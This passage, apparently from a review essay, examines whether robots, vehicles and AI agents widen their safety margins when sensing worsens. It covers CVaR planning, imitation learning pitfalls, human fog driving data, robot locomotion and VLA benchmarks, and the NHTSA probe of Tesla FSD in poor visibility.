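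*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but treats all returns above a cap as equal. With the right cap, the best policy is the same as under CVaR. Zeng and Dixit maximise the average return subject to a limit on CVaR, so good runs still contribute.

A robot that plans with CVaR may also abandon its plan halfway. Suppose a lift breaks down on a quarter of the delivery robot's runs, which loses 300 points, and the robot then has to pass the pillar. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of runs is exactly the runs with a breakdown. The best plan therefore maximises the average score after a breakdown, which means passing close for an average of 11 points. But a robot that recalculates CVaR at α = 0.25 after the breakdown values the close pass at 8 points and passes wide.

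To carry out the original plan, the robot has to raise its risk level to 1 after the breakdown. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best CVaR policy generally depends on what has already happened in the run. A tester could therefore see the safety margin change because of earlier luck, even though the sensor is the same.

Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that tracks the changing risk level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that this algorithm can miss the best policy however finely it divides the possible levels. Methods that track the reward accumulated so far don't have this flaw, and the link between CVaR and model error still holds.

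### Risk levels and target reliability

People choose a risk level, just as they choose a design code's target reliability, but α = 0.05 doesn't mean that 5 percent of runs may fail. With the margins that are best at that level, the tabletop robot falls about once in 90,000 stops with a clean lens and once in 21,000 with a dirty one.

To keep the chance of a fall constant, the designer would have to make α inversely proportional to σ. For example, the robot falls on 0.027 percent of stops at α = 1 and σ = 1 cm, and keeping that rate at σ = 4 cm requires α = 0.25. A code committee does this kind of calculation when it chooses partial factors, but researchers seldom do it when they choose a risk level. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), for instance, lists a risk level of 0.9 and a cost limit of 10 as fixed parameters.

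Wang and colleagues do give a formula for deriving the level from a tolerated failure rate. If the chance of failure over K steps must stay below ε, the total risk level at each step can be at most

1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K)

For a 1 percent chance of failure over 100 steps, or ten seconds, the formula gives 0.01 percent per step. The experiments set the total to 50 percent. At that setting, the formula guarantees almost nothing over 100 steps, so the 2.6 percent collision rate was measured, not ensured by the chosen risk level.

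## What imitation copies from the demonstrator

A policy that learns purely by imitation takes over the demonstrator's safety margin, which suited the demonstrator's own senses and skill. Suppose an expert steers the tabletop robot with a sensing error of σ = 1 cm. The expert aims to stop 3.5 cm short of the edge, and the robot falls about 3 times in 10,000. An imitator with σ = 4 cm that copies the 3.5 cm falls with probability

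Φ(−3.5/4) ≈ 0.19

or on about one stop in five. Its best margin would be 12.1 cm.

More demonstrations don't help, because the imitator only learns to copy the expert's 3.5 cm margin more exactly. Testing it on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem either, since the expert stops 3.5 cm short in those too.

In principle, an imitator could also copy the way an expert's margin changes. If the expert keeps a 3.5 cm margin with a clean lens and a 12.1 cm margin with a dirty one, an imitator looking through the same lens can learn to stop further back when the picture is smeared. This works only if the imitator can see what the expert was responding to and distinguish it from everything else that changed. The expert must also have been careful enough.

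The demonstrator's body also affects what a policy learns. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSteer*, recorded people doing three tabletop tasks with a handheld gripper and ran the resulting policies on two robot arms. Without obstacles, the arms completed the task in 49 of 60 trials. With obstacles, they completed it in 25 of 60 but collided in 58, so at least 23 of the successes included a collision. The policies could not have learned to avoid obstacles, because the demonstrations contained none and a handheld gripper has no elbow to keep clear of them.

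### When the teacher sees more than the student

Researchers often use a computer program as the teacher and give it information that the student lacks, such as a full map or the exact shape of the ground under a four-legged robot. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. They prove that the student that best fits the teacher's actions simply averages them over all the situations it can't tell apart:

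π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | f(s) = o]

Here s is the full situation, f(s) is the part that the student can see, and o is what it sees.

Suppose a teacher has an overhead camera that shows whether a child is standing behind a parked van. A child is there on one pass in 100. The teacher drives by at 10 km/h if there is a child and at 50 km/h if there isn't. A student that sees only the van and is trained to minimize squared error will drive by at 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 10 = 49.6 km/h. A careful driver who couldn't see behind the van would slow down every time, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it can always see whether a child is there.

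The student also never learns to search for information that the teacher already has. In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in the middle of a row of squares, and the goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and goes straight there. The student can see only a short distance, so it steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the goal is ten squares away and the student sees one square ahead, it takes about 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking toward one end and turning back once it sees that the goal isn't there would take an average of 19.

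In the same way, imitation can keep a student from learning a safe option. In another example, an agent faces four doors. Three are unlocked. Opening one of these earns 2 points, and opening either of the others loses 2 points. The fourth door is worth 1 point but needs a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. The teacher knows where the 2-point prize is and always opens that door. The student doesn't know, so it opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and loses 0.67 points on average. It should learn the code instead, but the teacher never demonstrates this. Reinforcement learning after imitation may not help, because the student has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

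Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, trains an extra network to predict the teacher's action from what the student can see. The student imitates the teacher where this prediction is good and learns from reward where it is poor. In the poorly predicted cases, the reward therefore has to encourage any safety margin. ADVISOR did better than imitation, reinforcement learning and standard combinations of the two across a range of simulated tasks.

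The researchers also found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to theirs. A simple precaution is therefore to have the demonstrator work from the robot's sensors. An expert who had to steer the tabletop robot with σ = 4 cm would have a reason to leave a margin of about 12 cm.

### Copying a sign of caution and missing its cause

Even when the student has all the information the expert has, it may learn to respond to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the network's input includes the dashboard, it can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly, but it fails on the road because the light comes on only after someone has braked. Removing the dashboard from the input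 forces the network to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

In the same way, an imitator could learn the wrong cue for slowing down in fog. Drivers who slow down in fog may also switch on their fog lamps, so the imitator could learn to slow down when the lamp indicator is lit. When it later drives into fog by itself, nobody has switched on the lamps, so it doesn't slow down.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that trained two policies to drive in a realistic video game. The policy that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it needed more than twice as many interventions. It also averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the policy without the path, though the number varied widely between runs. The likely explanation for these results is that the recent path shows what the driver has just been doing, and the driver usually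 keeps doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

The memory that lets a policy estimate its sensor's noise also lets it predict the expert's next action by repeating the last one. A policy that repeats actions this way would miss the moment when the expert starts to slow down, which is the part of the recording that matters most for a safety margin.

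The problem remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of it, including driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Each form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. *GABRIL* (2025) records where the demonstrator was looking and trains the network to attend to the same places. This could help an imitator connect a driver's braking with the pedestrian, but it can't help if the driver was cautious about something out of sight.

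### What correction by the expert repairs

An expert's demonstrations contain few near-failures. With σ = 1 cm and a margin of 3.5 cm, the expert's robot stops within 1 cm of the edge, or over it, about 0.6 percent of the time. With the same margin but σ = 4 cm, the imitator does so about 27 percent of the time, so it often reaches positions for which it has almost no examples.

The standard remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The student acts, an expert labels each situation the student reaches with the action the expert would have taken, and the student trains again on the enlarged data. This supplies the missing near-failures and teaches the student to recover from them. It also corrects many false associations. For example, if the brake light is off when the student approaches a pedestrian, the expert still labels the situation "brake", so the light no longer predicts the right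 action.

DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time. To reduce this, De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on many different combinations of inputs, then ask the expert only about situations where the resulting policies disagree. This took orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger. They also point out that a researcher may be unable to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained policy gets into. Their alternative is to run the policies and keep the one that earns the most reward, which again requires a reward that penalises danger.

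Correcting the student in situations it reached by itself doesn't close the imitation gap. Weihs and colleagues' averaging result holds for any mix of training situations, and adding these situations changes the mix but not what the student can see. The teacher with the overhead camera would still label most passes of the van "50 km/h".

Expert correction doesn't fix the copied margin either. Wherever the tabletop robot is, the expert's label is to stop 3.5 cm short of the edge. Learning to recover helps only if the robot has time to recover, and after a fall it is too late. A human expert who saw the robot fall repeatedly might start to recommend stopping earlier, but the usual procedure records what the expert would do, which may not suit the robot.

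### How careful drivers are in fog

Fog affects drivers and cameras at the same time, so an imitator could learn from human driving to slow down in it, but only as well as the drivers do. In the reaching and timing experiments, people often left too little room for their errors, and measurements on real roads are no more reassuring.

McCann and Fontaine (2016), in *Investigation of Driver Speed Choice and Crash Characteristics During Low Visibility Events*, measured speeds on a mountain stretch of Interstate 77 in Virginia. They compared these speeds with a safe speed, at which drivers can stop within the distance they can see. The table gives the results for southbound traffic at the foggiest point.

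| Visibility | Safe speed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 645 feet or more | 65 mph | 66.7 mph |
| 495–645 feet | 55 mph | 62.0 mph |
| 360–495 feet | 45 mph | 61.0 mph |
| 250–360 feet | 35 mph | 57.6 mph |
| 155–250 feet | 25 mph | 51.2 mph |
| Under 155 feet | under 25 mph | 44.3 mph |

Drivers slowed down in fog, but not nearly enough. When visibility fell from clear to between 155 and 250 feet, the safe speed dropped by 40 mph, while the average speed dropped by 15.5 mph, about 39 percent as much. Their average speed in that fog, 51.2 mph, would have been safe with about 440 feet of visibility.

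The safe speed allows for a stationary obstacle just out of sight, which is rare but does occur. Police described slow or stopped traffic ahead in 42 of the 58 low-visibility crashes. The crash rate per mile was about 8.5 times the rate in clear conditions, but this figure is uncertain because all 58 crashes happened on ten days.

Drivers on Interstate 64, also in Virginia, slowed even less in fog. McCann and Fontaine suggest that lights set into the road surface there may make drivers feel less need to slow down. Such lights help drivers stay in lane but don't reveal a stopped lorry.

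Drivers can also increase one safety margin while reducing another. *Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog* (White and Jeffery, 1980) reports the motorway measurements of close following that Saffarian and colleagues cite. In daytime fog with visibility of about 150 metres, most drivers had slowed enough to stop within the distance they could see, but the share following within two seconds of the vehicle ahead had more than doubled in every lane.

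In a simulator study by Saffarian and colleagues, drivers following a car at 80 km/h stayed 59 metres behind it in clear conditions but only 26 metres behind it in fog, which cut their time gap from about 2.7 to 1.2 seconds. Saffarian and colleagues don't consider this irrational, given how much a visible lead car helps the driver, and they advise drivers to slow down rather than drop back. A policy trained to imitate these drivers would copy the short gap even if it had radar and a precise map and so might not need that help.

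One participant drove at about 40 km/h in the fog to be able to stop for an obstacle, and ended up some 4.5 km behind the lead car. The researchers excluded this run from the analysis, which was reasonable because the task was to follow that car. But a developer who keeps only the demonstrations that complete a task could remove the most careful ones in the same way.

People may also respond to how a scene looks rather than how much they can see. *Foggy perception slows us down* also tested a reversed fog that hid nearby things more than distant ones. Drivers averaged 67.9 km/h in clear conditions and 104.4 km/h in the reversed fog. An imitator trained on such driving would learn to go faster when its view got worse.

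### Robot models that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start from a large model trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations. Most tests of these models under changed conditions measure how often they still succeed.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on simulated household tasks, changing one thing at a time. The table gives success rates for some of them and, in the last row, for a newer model from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

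| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| w²VLA (2026) | 88.6% | 9.8% | 87.0% | 88.1% | 67.3% |

Changes in lighting or noise barely affect the newer model's performance, but moving the camera still makes it fail. Models with a second camera on the robot's wrist generally performed better under new lighting, probably because the close-up view changes less.

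Some failures look like causal confusion. Success dropped sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the target object, which suggests that the models had learned its usual position. When they kept the scene the same but named a different object in the instruction, the models still tended to carry out the original task.

These figures only measure robustness. A robot that stops safely because it can't find a cup and one that sweeps the cup off the table both count as failures, and a success can include a collision.

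Benchmarks from 2026 have started to count such harm. *RoboPRO* (2026) compared three models in tidy and cluttered scenes. In clutter, they succeeded in 47, 40 and 61 percent of runs, but in only 33, 28 and 48 percent when unsafe contact also counted as failure. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures the force of contact, how far the robot displaces other objects and how much it tilts what it is holding. It found that models with near-perfect success rates still differed in safety. One likely reason is that training penalises differences from the demonstrated movement but not force. A policy with near-perfect success became safer after further training on pairs of successful runs, labelled to show which was safer. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to robots that navigate by written directions, and records their smallest clearance and near misses.

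These comparisons vary the policy, how cluttered the scene is, or how collisions are simulated. None of them makes perception worse while keeping the task fixed, so they don't show whether a robot slows down, presses more gently or keeps further away when it sees less well.

*SentryVLA* (2026) describes a real robot arm that, under the control of π0, kept moving towards the limit of its reach until its built-in safety system stopped it. An added monitor gave an early warning. In separate trials with changed lighting, a method for choosing among several proposed movements raised success on one task from 47 to 70 percent, but this again measures task success rather than safety margins.

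### Whether a robot model's confidence tracks its success

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four VLA models that choose each movement from a list of options and assign every option a probability. They treated the average probability of the chosen options as the model's confidence that it would complete the task. In most of the tests that tracked this confidence over time, it matched actual success best about halfway through a task. It can stay high after an irreversible failure, since the model may still assign a high probability to its next movement.

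Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut one measure of calibration error by up to about 40 percent. But the robot still acted on the original instruction, so its movements stayed the same.

Better confidence need not change a safety margin, as the tabletop robot shows. Suppose an imitator chooses its stopping point from options 1 cm apart, and has learned from an expert who always aims 3.5 cm short with σ = 1 cm. If the imitator's own σ is also 1 cm, it can give the most likely option a probability of about 28 percent. At σ = 4 cm, this falls to about 10 percent, because the imitator is less sure where the expert would have stopped. The most likely option is still 3.5 cm short of the estimated edge, so a robot that always takes it keeps the same margin, even though its lower confidence is a useful warning.

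Other work tries to make such warnings more reliable. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports that averaging uncertainty over a whole task often hides signs of failure, so it gives more weight to moments of erratic movement. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the chance of success from a model's internal signals, a method that also works for models that don't choose actions from a list. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), developers generally calibrate failure detectors under familiar conditions, but the detectors matter most under unfamiliar ones. It found that training and calibrating them on deliberately altered scenes improved their performance.

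Zollo and Zemel sketch a rule that would stop a robot when its confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task and the robot is within a few inches of an object. In one recorded run, this rule would have stopped the arm before it knocked over a wine bottle. In another, confidence fell below the threshold during a successful grasp. They present the rule as an illustration, not a tested method, and didn't build the detector of nearby objects that it needs.

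## Robots and vehicles when their sensing gets worse

A robot arm whose camera fails has little else to guide it, but a walking robot can also feel the ground. Its cameras and laser scanners detect what lies ahead, while sensors in its joints and body measure how it is moving and detect when a foot has hit something. With these body sensors, legged robots now keep their footing in fog, in snow and even with their cameras covered. This makes them robust, but a cautious robot would also leave more room for error when it couldn't see well, by walking more slowly, lifting its feet higher, staying back from edges or testing the ground before stepping on it.

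### A robot that learned when to trust its map

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that uses laser or depth-camera readings to map the height of the ground around it. The map can be badly wrong. Shiny floors show up as trenches, deep snow and tall grass look solid, and when the feet slip, the robot misjudges its own position and the map shifts.

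Training had two stages, both in a simulator. First, a teacher policy learned to walk by reinforcement learning, with exact data on the terrain, the friction and any pushes. Then a student policy learned to copy the teacher's actions using a noisy map and the robot's joint and motion sensors. The student also had to reconstruct the true terrain, which encouraged it to retain information from earlier foot contacts.

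The part of the student that combines these sources is a belief encoder. In simplified notation, it computes

b′ = RNN(p, m, h)

α = L(g₁(b′))

b = g₂(b′) + α·m

Here p stands for the joint and motion readings, m for a summary of the current map, and h for the memory of a recurrent network (RNN). The network combines all three into a first estimate, b′. The functions g₁ and g₂ are small networks, and L is the logistic function, which keeps each value of α between 0 and 1. The encoder passes parts of the map summary into the final belief b where α is near 1 and blocks them where it is near 0. The belief helps determine how the legs move.

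The student policy learned when not to rely on the map from the map errors in its training, without a hand-written rule. In training, 60 percent of runs had ordinary noise, 30 percent had large offsets in the map, and 10 percent had so much noise that the map was useless. The simulator chose one of these conditions at the start of each run and kept it, so the policy could estimate the map's quality from how well it matched what the robot sensed through its feet.

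The robot did not fall in any of its field deployments. It completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes; a hiking planner suggests 76 minutes for people. In an underground robotics competition, four ANYmals covered more than 1,700 metres without falling, in places through dust, fog and smoke.

In controlled tests by Miki and colleagues, the robot discovered each hazard by contact and then recovered. When they covered its sensors and told it to walk up and down two steps, it bumped into the first step, revised its estimate of the terrain and climbed. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. It also walked towards a transparent block as if the floor were flat, and adjusted its gait only after touching it.

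The robot did hesitate in front of steps higher than 32 centimetres, which it had learned were at or beyond its physical limits. But it could see those steps clearly, so it was responding to a known danger and not to uncertainty.

Contact with the ground can't warn a robot about a drop if the robot has already stepped off. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that when the robot's view of a drop is blocked, the policy acts as if the ground continues, so the robot might step off. They suggest that a policy with an explicit estimate of its uncertainty could learn to be more careful, for example by probing with a foot.

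The student's training probably contributes to this problem. The teacher could always see the drop, so it never had to probe for one. If the ground usually continues beyond a hidden edge, the student will mostly learn to keep walking.

Robots that always walk blind learn a kind of safety margin, but it is fixed, like that of the tabletop robot that can't tell whether its lens is dirty. Van Marum, Sabatelli and Kasaei (2023) observe in *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* that blind two-legged walkers take higher, more conservative steps on difficult ground. They adapted the belief encoder to a simulated two-legged robot to avoid the inefficiency of stepping this way everywhere.

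A robot with a belief encoder could do better by raising its feet only when its map is poor. Miki and colleagues' speed measurements don't test this, because they compare two separately trained policies. Their controller walked at 1.2 metres a second on flat ground, and an earlier blind controller walked at 0.6. The difference shows the benefit of sight, but not whether a single policy slows down when it loses its sight.

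### Finding obstacles by walking into them

The navigation policy in Jin, Zhang and colleagues' *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) sets the speed and direction of an ANYmal robot whose map may be missing obstacles or pits, while Miki and colleagues' controller moves the legs. The policy needed to learn to touch an unseen obstacle and then step sideways around it. Jin and colleagues decided against using a teacher with full information because it would walk around every obstacle and never demonstrate this behavior.

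They used reinforcement learning instead, with half of the obstacles and pits missing from the robot's map. They also trained a policy that could see everything, then tested both policies with 100 simulated robots at a time. They counted each failed run as 30 seconds in their average times. The last column below is an estimate of the average time for successful runs only.

| Hazards on the map | Success, trained with all visible | Success, trained with half hidden | Time per success, trained with half hidden |
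|---|---|---|---|
| All obstacles | 93.3% | 93.7% | 8.5 s |
| Half the obstacles | 54.0% | 92.0% | 8.8 s |
| No obstacles | 33.3% | 84.0% | 8.9 s |
| All pits | 99.7% | 98.0% | 8.3 s |
| Half the pits | 74.0% | 92.7% | 8.2 s |
| No pits | 57.3% | 93.0% | 8.3 s |

Training with hidden hazards made the robot much more robust. When the map showed none of the obstacles, the robot's body was in contact with them for about half a second per run, compared with almost five seconds for the other policy, which tended to get stuck.

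But the robot took almost the same time however much of the map was missing, which suggests it didn't slow down. At first it had no reason to, because a hidden obstacle looks like open ground. After a collision, it could have inferred that its map was unreliable and been more careful for the rest of the run, but the times show little sign of this. The reward also discouraged slowing down, since it penalised every step before arrival and very low speeds far from the goal.

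The policy trained with hidden hazards may have learned to keep a small fixed safety margin. When every pit was visible, it took about 8.3 seconds per successful run, compared with 7.3 for the policy trained with full visibility. Grabowsky and colleagues' uninformed car similarly kept a larger gap even when its view was correct. But the first policy's longer time could also mean that it learned a less efficient route.

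In a laboratory, the policy steered a real ANYmal robot around obstacles it couldn't see at all, and got it out of a pit after one missed step. Detecting obstacles by bumping into them suits a slow robot that can survive the contact, but a car can't locate pedestrians that way. Jin and colleagues also found that the policy couldn't handle kinds of map error absent from its training. They suggest linking navigation and walking more closely so that a robot can probe uncertain ground safely.

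### A robot that estimates its own sensing error

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides an explicit estimate of uncertainty, which Miki and colleagues' controller lacked. The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, uses a forward-facing depth camera to leap gaps and climb platforms. When the camera image looks unreliable, the robot ignores it and walks by feel.

The teacher again learns from an accurate terrain map. But on ordinary ground, such as slopes and stairs, the researchers hide the map in 40 percent of runs, so the teacher also has to learn to walk without it. When the student's camera fails in training, the student copies what the teacher does without the map. This removes much of the mismatch between them, because both now have the same information.

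The student estimates the teacher's summary of the terrain from camera images. For each number z in that summary, it produces an estimate ẑ and a measure of uncertainty ℓ, and training minimises

½·((z − ẑ)²·e^(−ℓ) + ℓ)

If the squared error averages 4 on a certain kind of image, this loss is lowest when e^ℓ is also 4, or σ is 2. The student therefore learns to estimate the typical size of its own errors. In one example, ℓ rose sharply while the robot was in the air over a gap, because the edges had left the camera's view.

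PROOF uses this estimate only to help decide whether to use the camera, though a policy could also use it to widen its margin gradually. A separate network, trained on images labelled as good or corrupted, scores each image. The policy stops using the camera when the score falls below 0.5 and starts again when it reaches 0.8. While the camera is in use, the part of the policy that moves the legs receives ẑ but not ℓ, so it can't lift the feet a little higher when the estimate is slightly worse. The blind gait and the scoring network came from training, but the researchers set the two thresholds.

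The table shows results from 100 simulated runs on each terrain, all with badly corrupted images. The comparison policy also learned from the partly blind teacher but had no uncertainty estimate or switch. The speed score is 1 when the robot moves forward at the commanded speed.

| Terrain | Success without the switch | Speed score | Success with PROOF | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 96% | 0.83 | 100% | 0.86 |
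| Uphill | 79% | 0.76 | 99% | 0.79 |
| Downhill | 84% | 0.75 | 100% | 0.78 |
| Stairs up | 73% | 0.69 | 95% | 0.72 |
| Stairs down | 91% | 0.71 | 100% | 0.93 |

A third policy, whose teacher had never walked blind, failed every run. Most of the robustness therefore comes from learning to walk blind, and the switch adds 4 to 22 percentage points.

These results are weak evidence about caution, because the speed score falls if the robot slows down. A policy that halved its speed whenever its camera failed would score worse, even if slowing down was the right thing to do.

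The training reward has the same bias. A robot that walks perfectly earns up to 3.5 points per step: 1.5 for matching the commanded speed, 1 for matching the commanded turn, and 1 for staying upright. If the command is 1 metre a second and the robot walks at half that speed, the first part drops to

1.5 × e^(−0.5²/0.25) ≈ 0.55

At half speed, the robot loses about 0.95 points per step. With 50 steps a second and future rewards discounted by 1 percent per step, this adds up to about 37 points over one second. A robot that falls loses up to 350 points of future reward. If we ignore the smaller terms, slowing down for a second is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a fall by more than about 11 percentage points.

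This design is defensible because a walking controller is supposed to follow commands, and a person or navigation system can choose a lower speed when visibility is poor. But whoever sets the speed needs an estimate of how unreliable the camera is, and Wang and colleagues caution that their uncertainty measure is relative, not a calibrated estimate of terrain error.

Tests on the real robot used six kinds of interference, including a covered camera, a flashlight and a waving mirror. The robot succeeded in 113 of the 120 trials in which it had to move. All seven failures happened on stairs. Five of them involved artificial motion blur, which caused half of the stair trials where it was used to fail. Blur mixes old frames with new ones, so the image may have looked like real terrain slightly out of place. In simulation, the switch missed about 3 percent of corrupted images of the kinds used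 in training, but 24 percent of those with unfamiliar stripes or reflections.

The researchers never hid the map during training on gaps, beams or high platforms, because a robot can't cross these obstacles blind. If the camera fails just before a gap, the robot should stop, but it never practiced this in training. The researchers also left these obstacles out of the tests with corrupted images.

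### Underwater vehicles in fog and noise

In *Towards End to End Motion Planning and Execution for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Shafer and Gal (2026) trained a simulated underwater vehicle to steer around a cube, a cone and a cylinder using a camera and sonar. It learned from 80 human demonstrations and a reward that heavily penalized collisions. All its sensors were perfect during training.

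The researchers then added noise to the sensors. In the areas where the vehicle had trained, it reached its goal in 58 of 60 runs, compared with 59 of 60 without noise. When they made the water much foggier and removed the noise only from the sonar, it reached its goal in all 66 runs.

This is strong robustness, but probably not caution. The policy was trained without noise, so it could not have learned to keep a larger margin when its sensors were noisy. The fog also affected only the camera, so the vehicle could still rely on sonar.

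Success rates can be misleading. For an unfamiliar goal near the cylinder, the vehicle succeeded in 2 of 20 runs with perfect sensors, 5 of 20 with noise, and 8 of 20 with both fog and noise. Shafer and Gal think the vehicle was stuck in front of a shape the policy had never seen and that random errors occasionally freed it, not that the policy coped better. With so few runs, the improvement could also be partly chance.

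The conventional planner in the same study had an explicit margin. The researchers enlarged every obstacle on its map by 1 metre to allow for the vehicle's size and for errors in following the path. Like the allowance for position error in industrial robot standards, this margin was chosen by people and stays the same until someone changes it.

In the air, Kahn and colleagues' drone did slow down, but in response to unfamiliar situations and not to a worsening camera.

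### Tesla's cars in poor visibility

A car using Full Self-Driving can respond to fog by slowing down or increasing its gap, or by warning the human driver, who is supposed to be supervising, to take over. NHTSA's investigation has increasingly focused on the warning. When NHTSA opened it in October 2024, the suspected defect was a failure to "react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". By March 2026, NHTSA described the defect as a failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately.

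That month the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes a recall. NHTSA (2026) opened the analysis to assess whether the system alerts drivers early enough for them to respond. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining six more crashes that may be related, in addition to the nine already in the file.

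Tesla added its system for detecting degraded visibility when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, says that NHTSA is also looking at a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. People made that decision, and it could leave drivers with less time to react even if the car detected fog as well as before.

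It is less clear which parts of the car's own response came from training. NHTSA's published findings don't establish whether a trained network or a written rule determines that visibility is too poor, or what makes the car slow down. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how the system identifies an obscured view.

The agency also asks for the time between each stage, from the moment an obscured view appears to the moment the system disengages. These delays matter a great deal. Suppose a car can detect a stopped vehicle 100 metres away in fog and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the car starts braking by itself after half a second, its stopping distance at speed v is

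0.5·v + v²/14

It can then stop in time from about 34 metres a second, or 123 km/h. If detection, the warning and the driver's reaction take 3.5 seconds in total, the highest safe speed drops to about 20 metres a second, or 73 km/h. A car that relies on its driver to take over therefore needs a much larger margin than one that brakes by itself, and must start slowing earlier.

NHTSA has also asked how far away the system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Comparing those distances with records of the cars' speeds and gaps would directly test whether the cars adjust their margins by the right amount.

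Weak evidence suggests that Tesla has since changed how its cars respond. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) reports that version 15 of the software, released in November 2026, improved speed control in bad weather. But the article is AI-generated, gives no measurements and doesn't explain whether the change came from training or from a new rule.

Braking too readily is also a fault, though regulators have treated it as less serious. On the day NHTSA sent its July letter, it closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in Teslas because it had found little hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This matches the tabletop example, where a margin that is too large is a much less serious error than one that is too small. But unexpected braking doesn't show that a car is careful in fog, since the car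 may brake just as often on a clear day.

### Why crash rates can't show a margin response

A tester has to measure where a robot stops to tell whether it adjusts its safety margin. Suppose one tabletop robot keeps the best margin for the state of its lens, 3.5 cm when the lens is clean and 12.1 cm when it is dirty, while a second robot always keeps 12.1 cm. With a dirty lens, both fall on 0.12 percent of stops. With a clean lens, the first falls on 0.027 percent of stops and the second almost never falls. Only the first robot adjusts its margin, but the second looks better judged by falls alone, and its fall rate changes more when the lens gets dirty.

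Crash rates on real roads are also hard to estimate. Calculating a rate from the nine Tesla crashes would require the number of miles that the cars drove in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for mileage by month, driving mode and model, but those totals wouldn't separate foggy miles from clear ones. With only nine crashes, the long-run average for the same amount of driving could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17, assuming that the count varies only by chance. The true count may also be higher than nine, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

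Drivers also affect the crash rate. A driver who takes over in time prevents a crash, however badly the software was handling the fog. Some drivers may switch the system off as soon as visibility drops, which would leave mostly milder conditions in the data. A low crash rate could therefore be due to the drivers' caution rather than the policy's safety margins.

Speed and following distance are much more informative than crash counts. A car produces these measurements every second, so a few foggy drives could show whether it slows down, long before there were enough crashes to compare. Outsiders rarely see such data. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn even about fatal crashes.

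## Whether language model agents know when they may be wrong, and whether they ask

A language model agent is a language model that uses software tools. It searches files, runs commands and reads the results until it judges the task finished. A tester has to infer how careful a self-driving car is from its speed and the gap it keeps, but an agent can also state how likely it is to succeed, which makes its uncertainty easier to study.

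Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old backup of a database. The instruction is ambiguous if there are three backups. The agent's information may also be incomplete, if the command that lists backups shows only the first hundred, or stale, if a colleague has started using one of the backups since the agent looked. These problems take the place of sensing error. They can't be measured in a common unit like the centimetre, so the nearest equivalent of σ is the probability that the planned action is wrong.

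A language model agent's safety margin consists of extra steps rather than physical distance. An agent asked to delete a backup can check when someone last used each one, ask the user which one to delete, move the file somewhere recoverable, or stop. All of these take time, and asking also takes the user's attention. An agent with an appropriate margin would take more of these steps when it was more likely to be wrong, and when a mistake would do more harm.

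### Predictions of success

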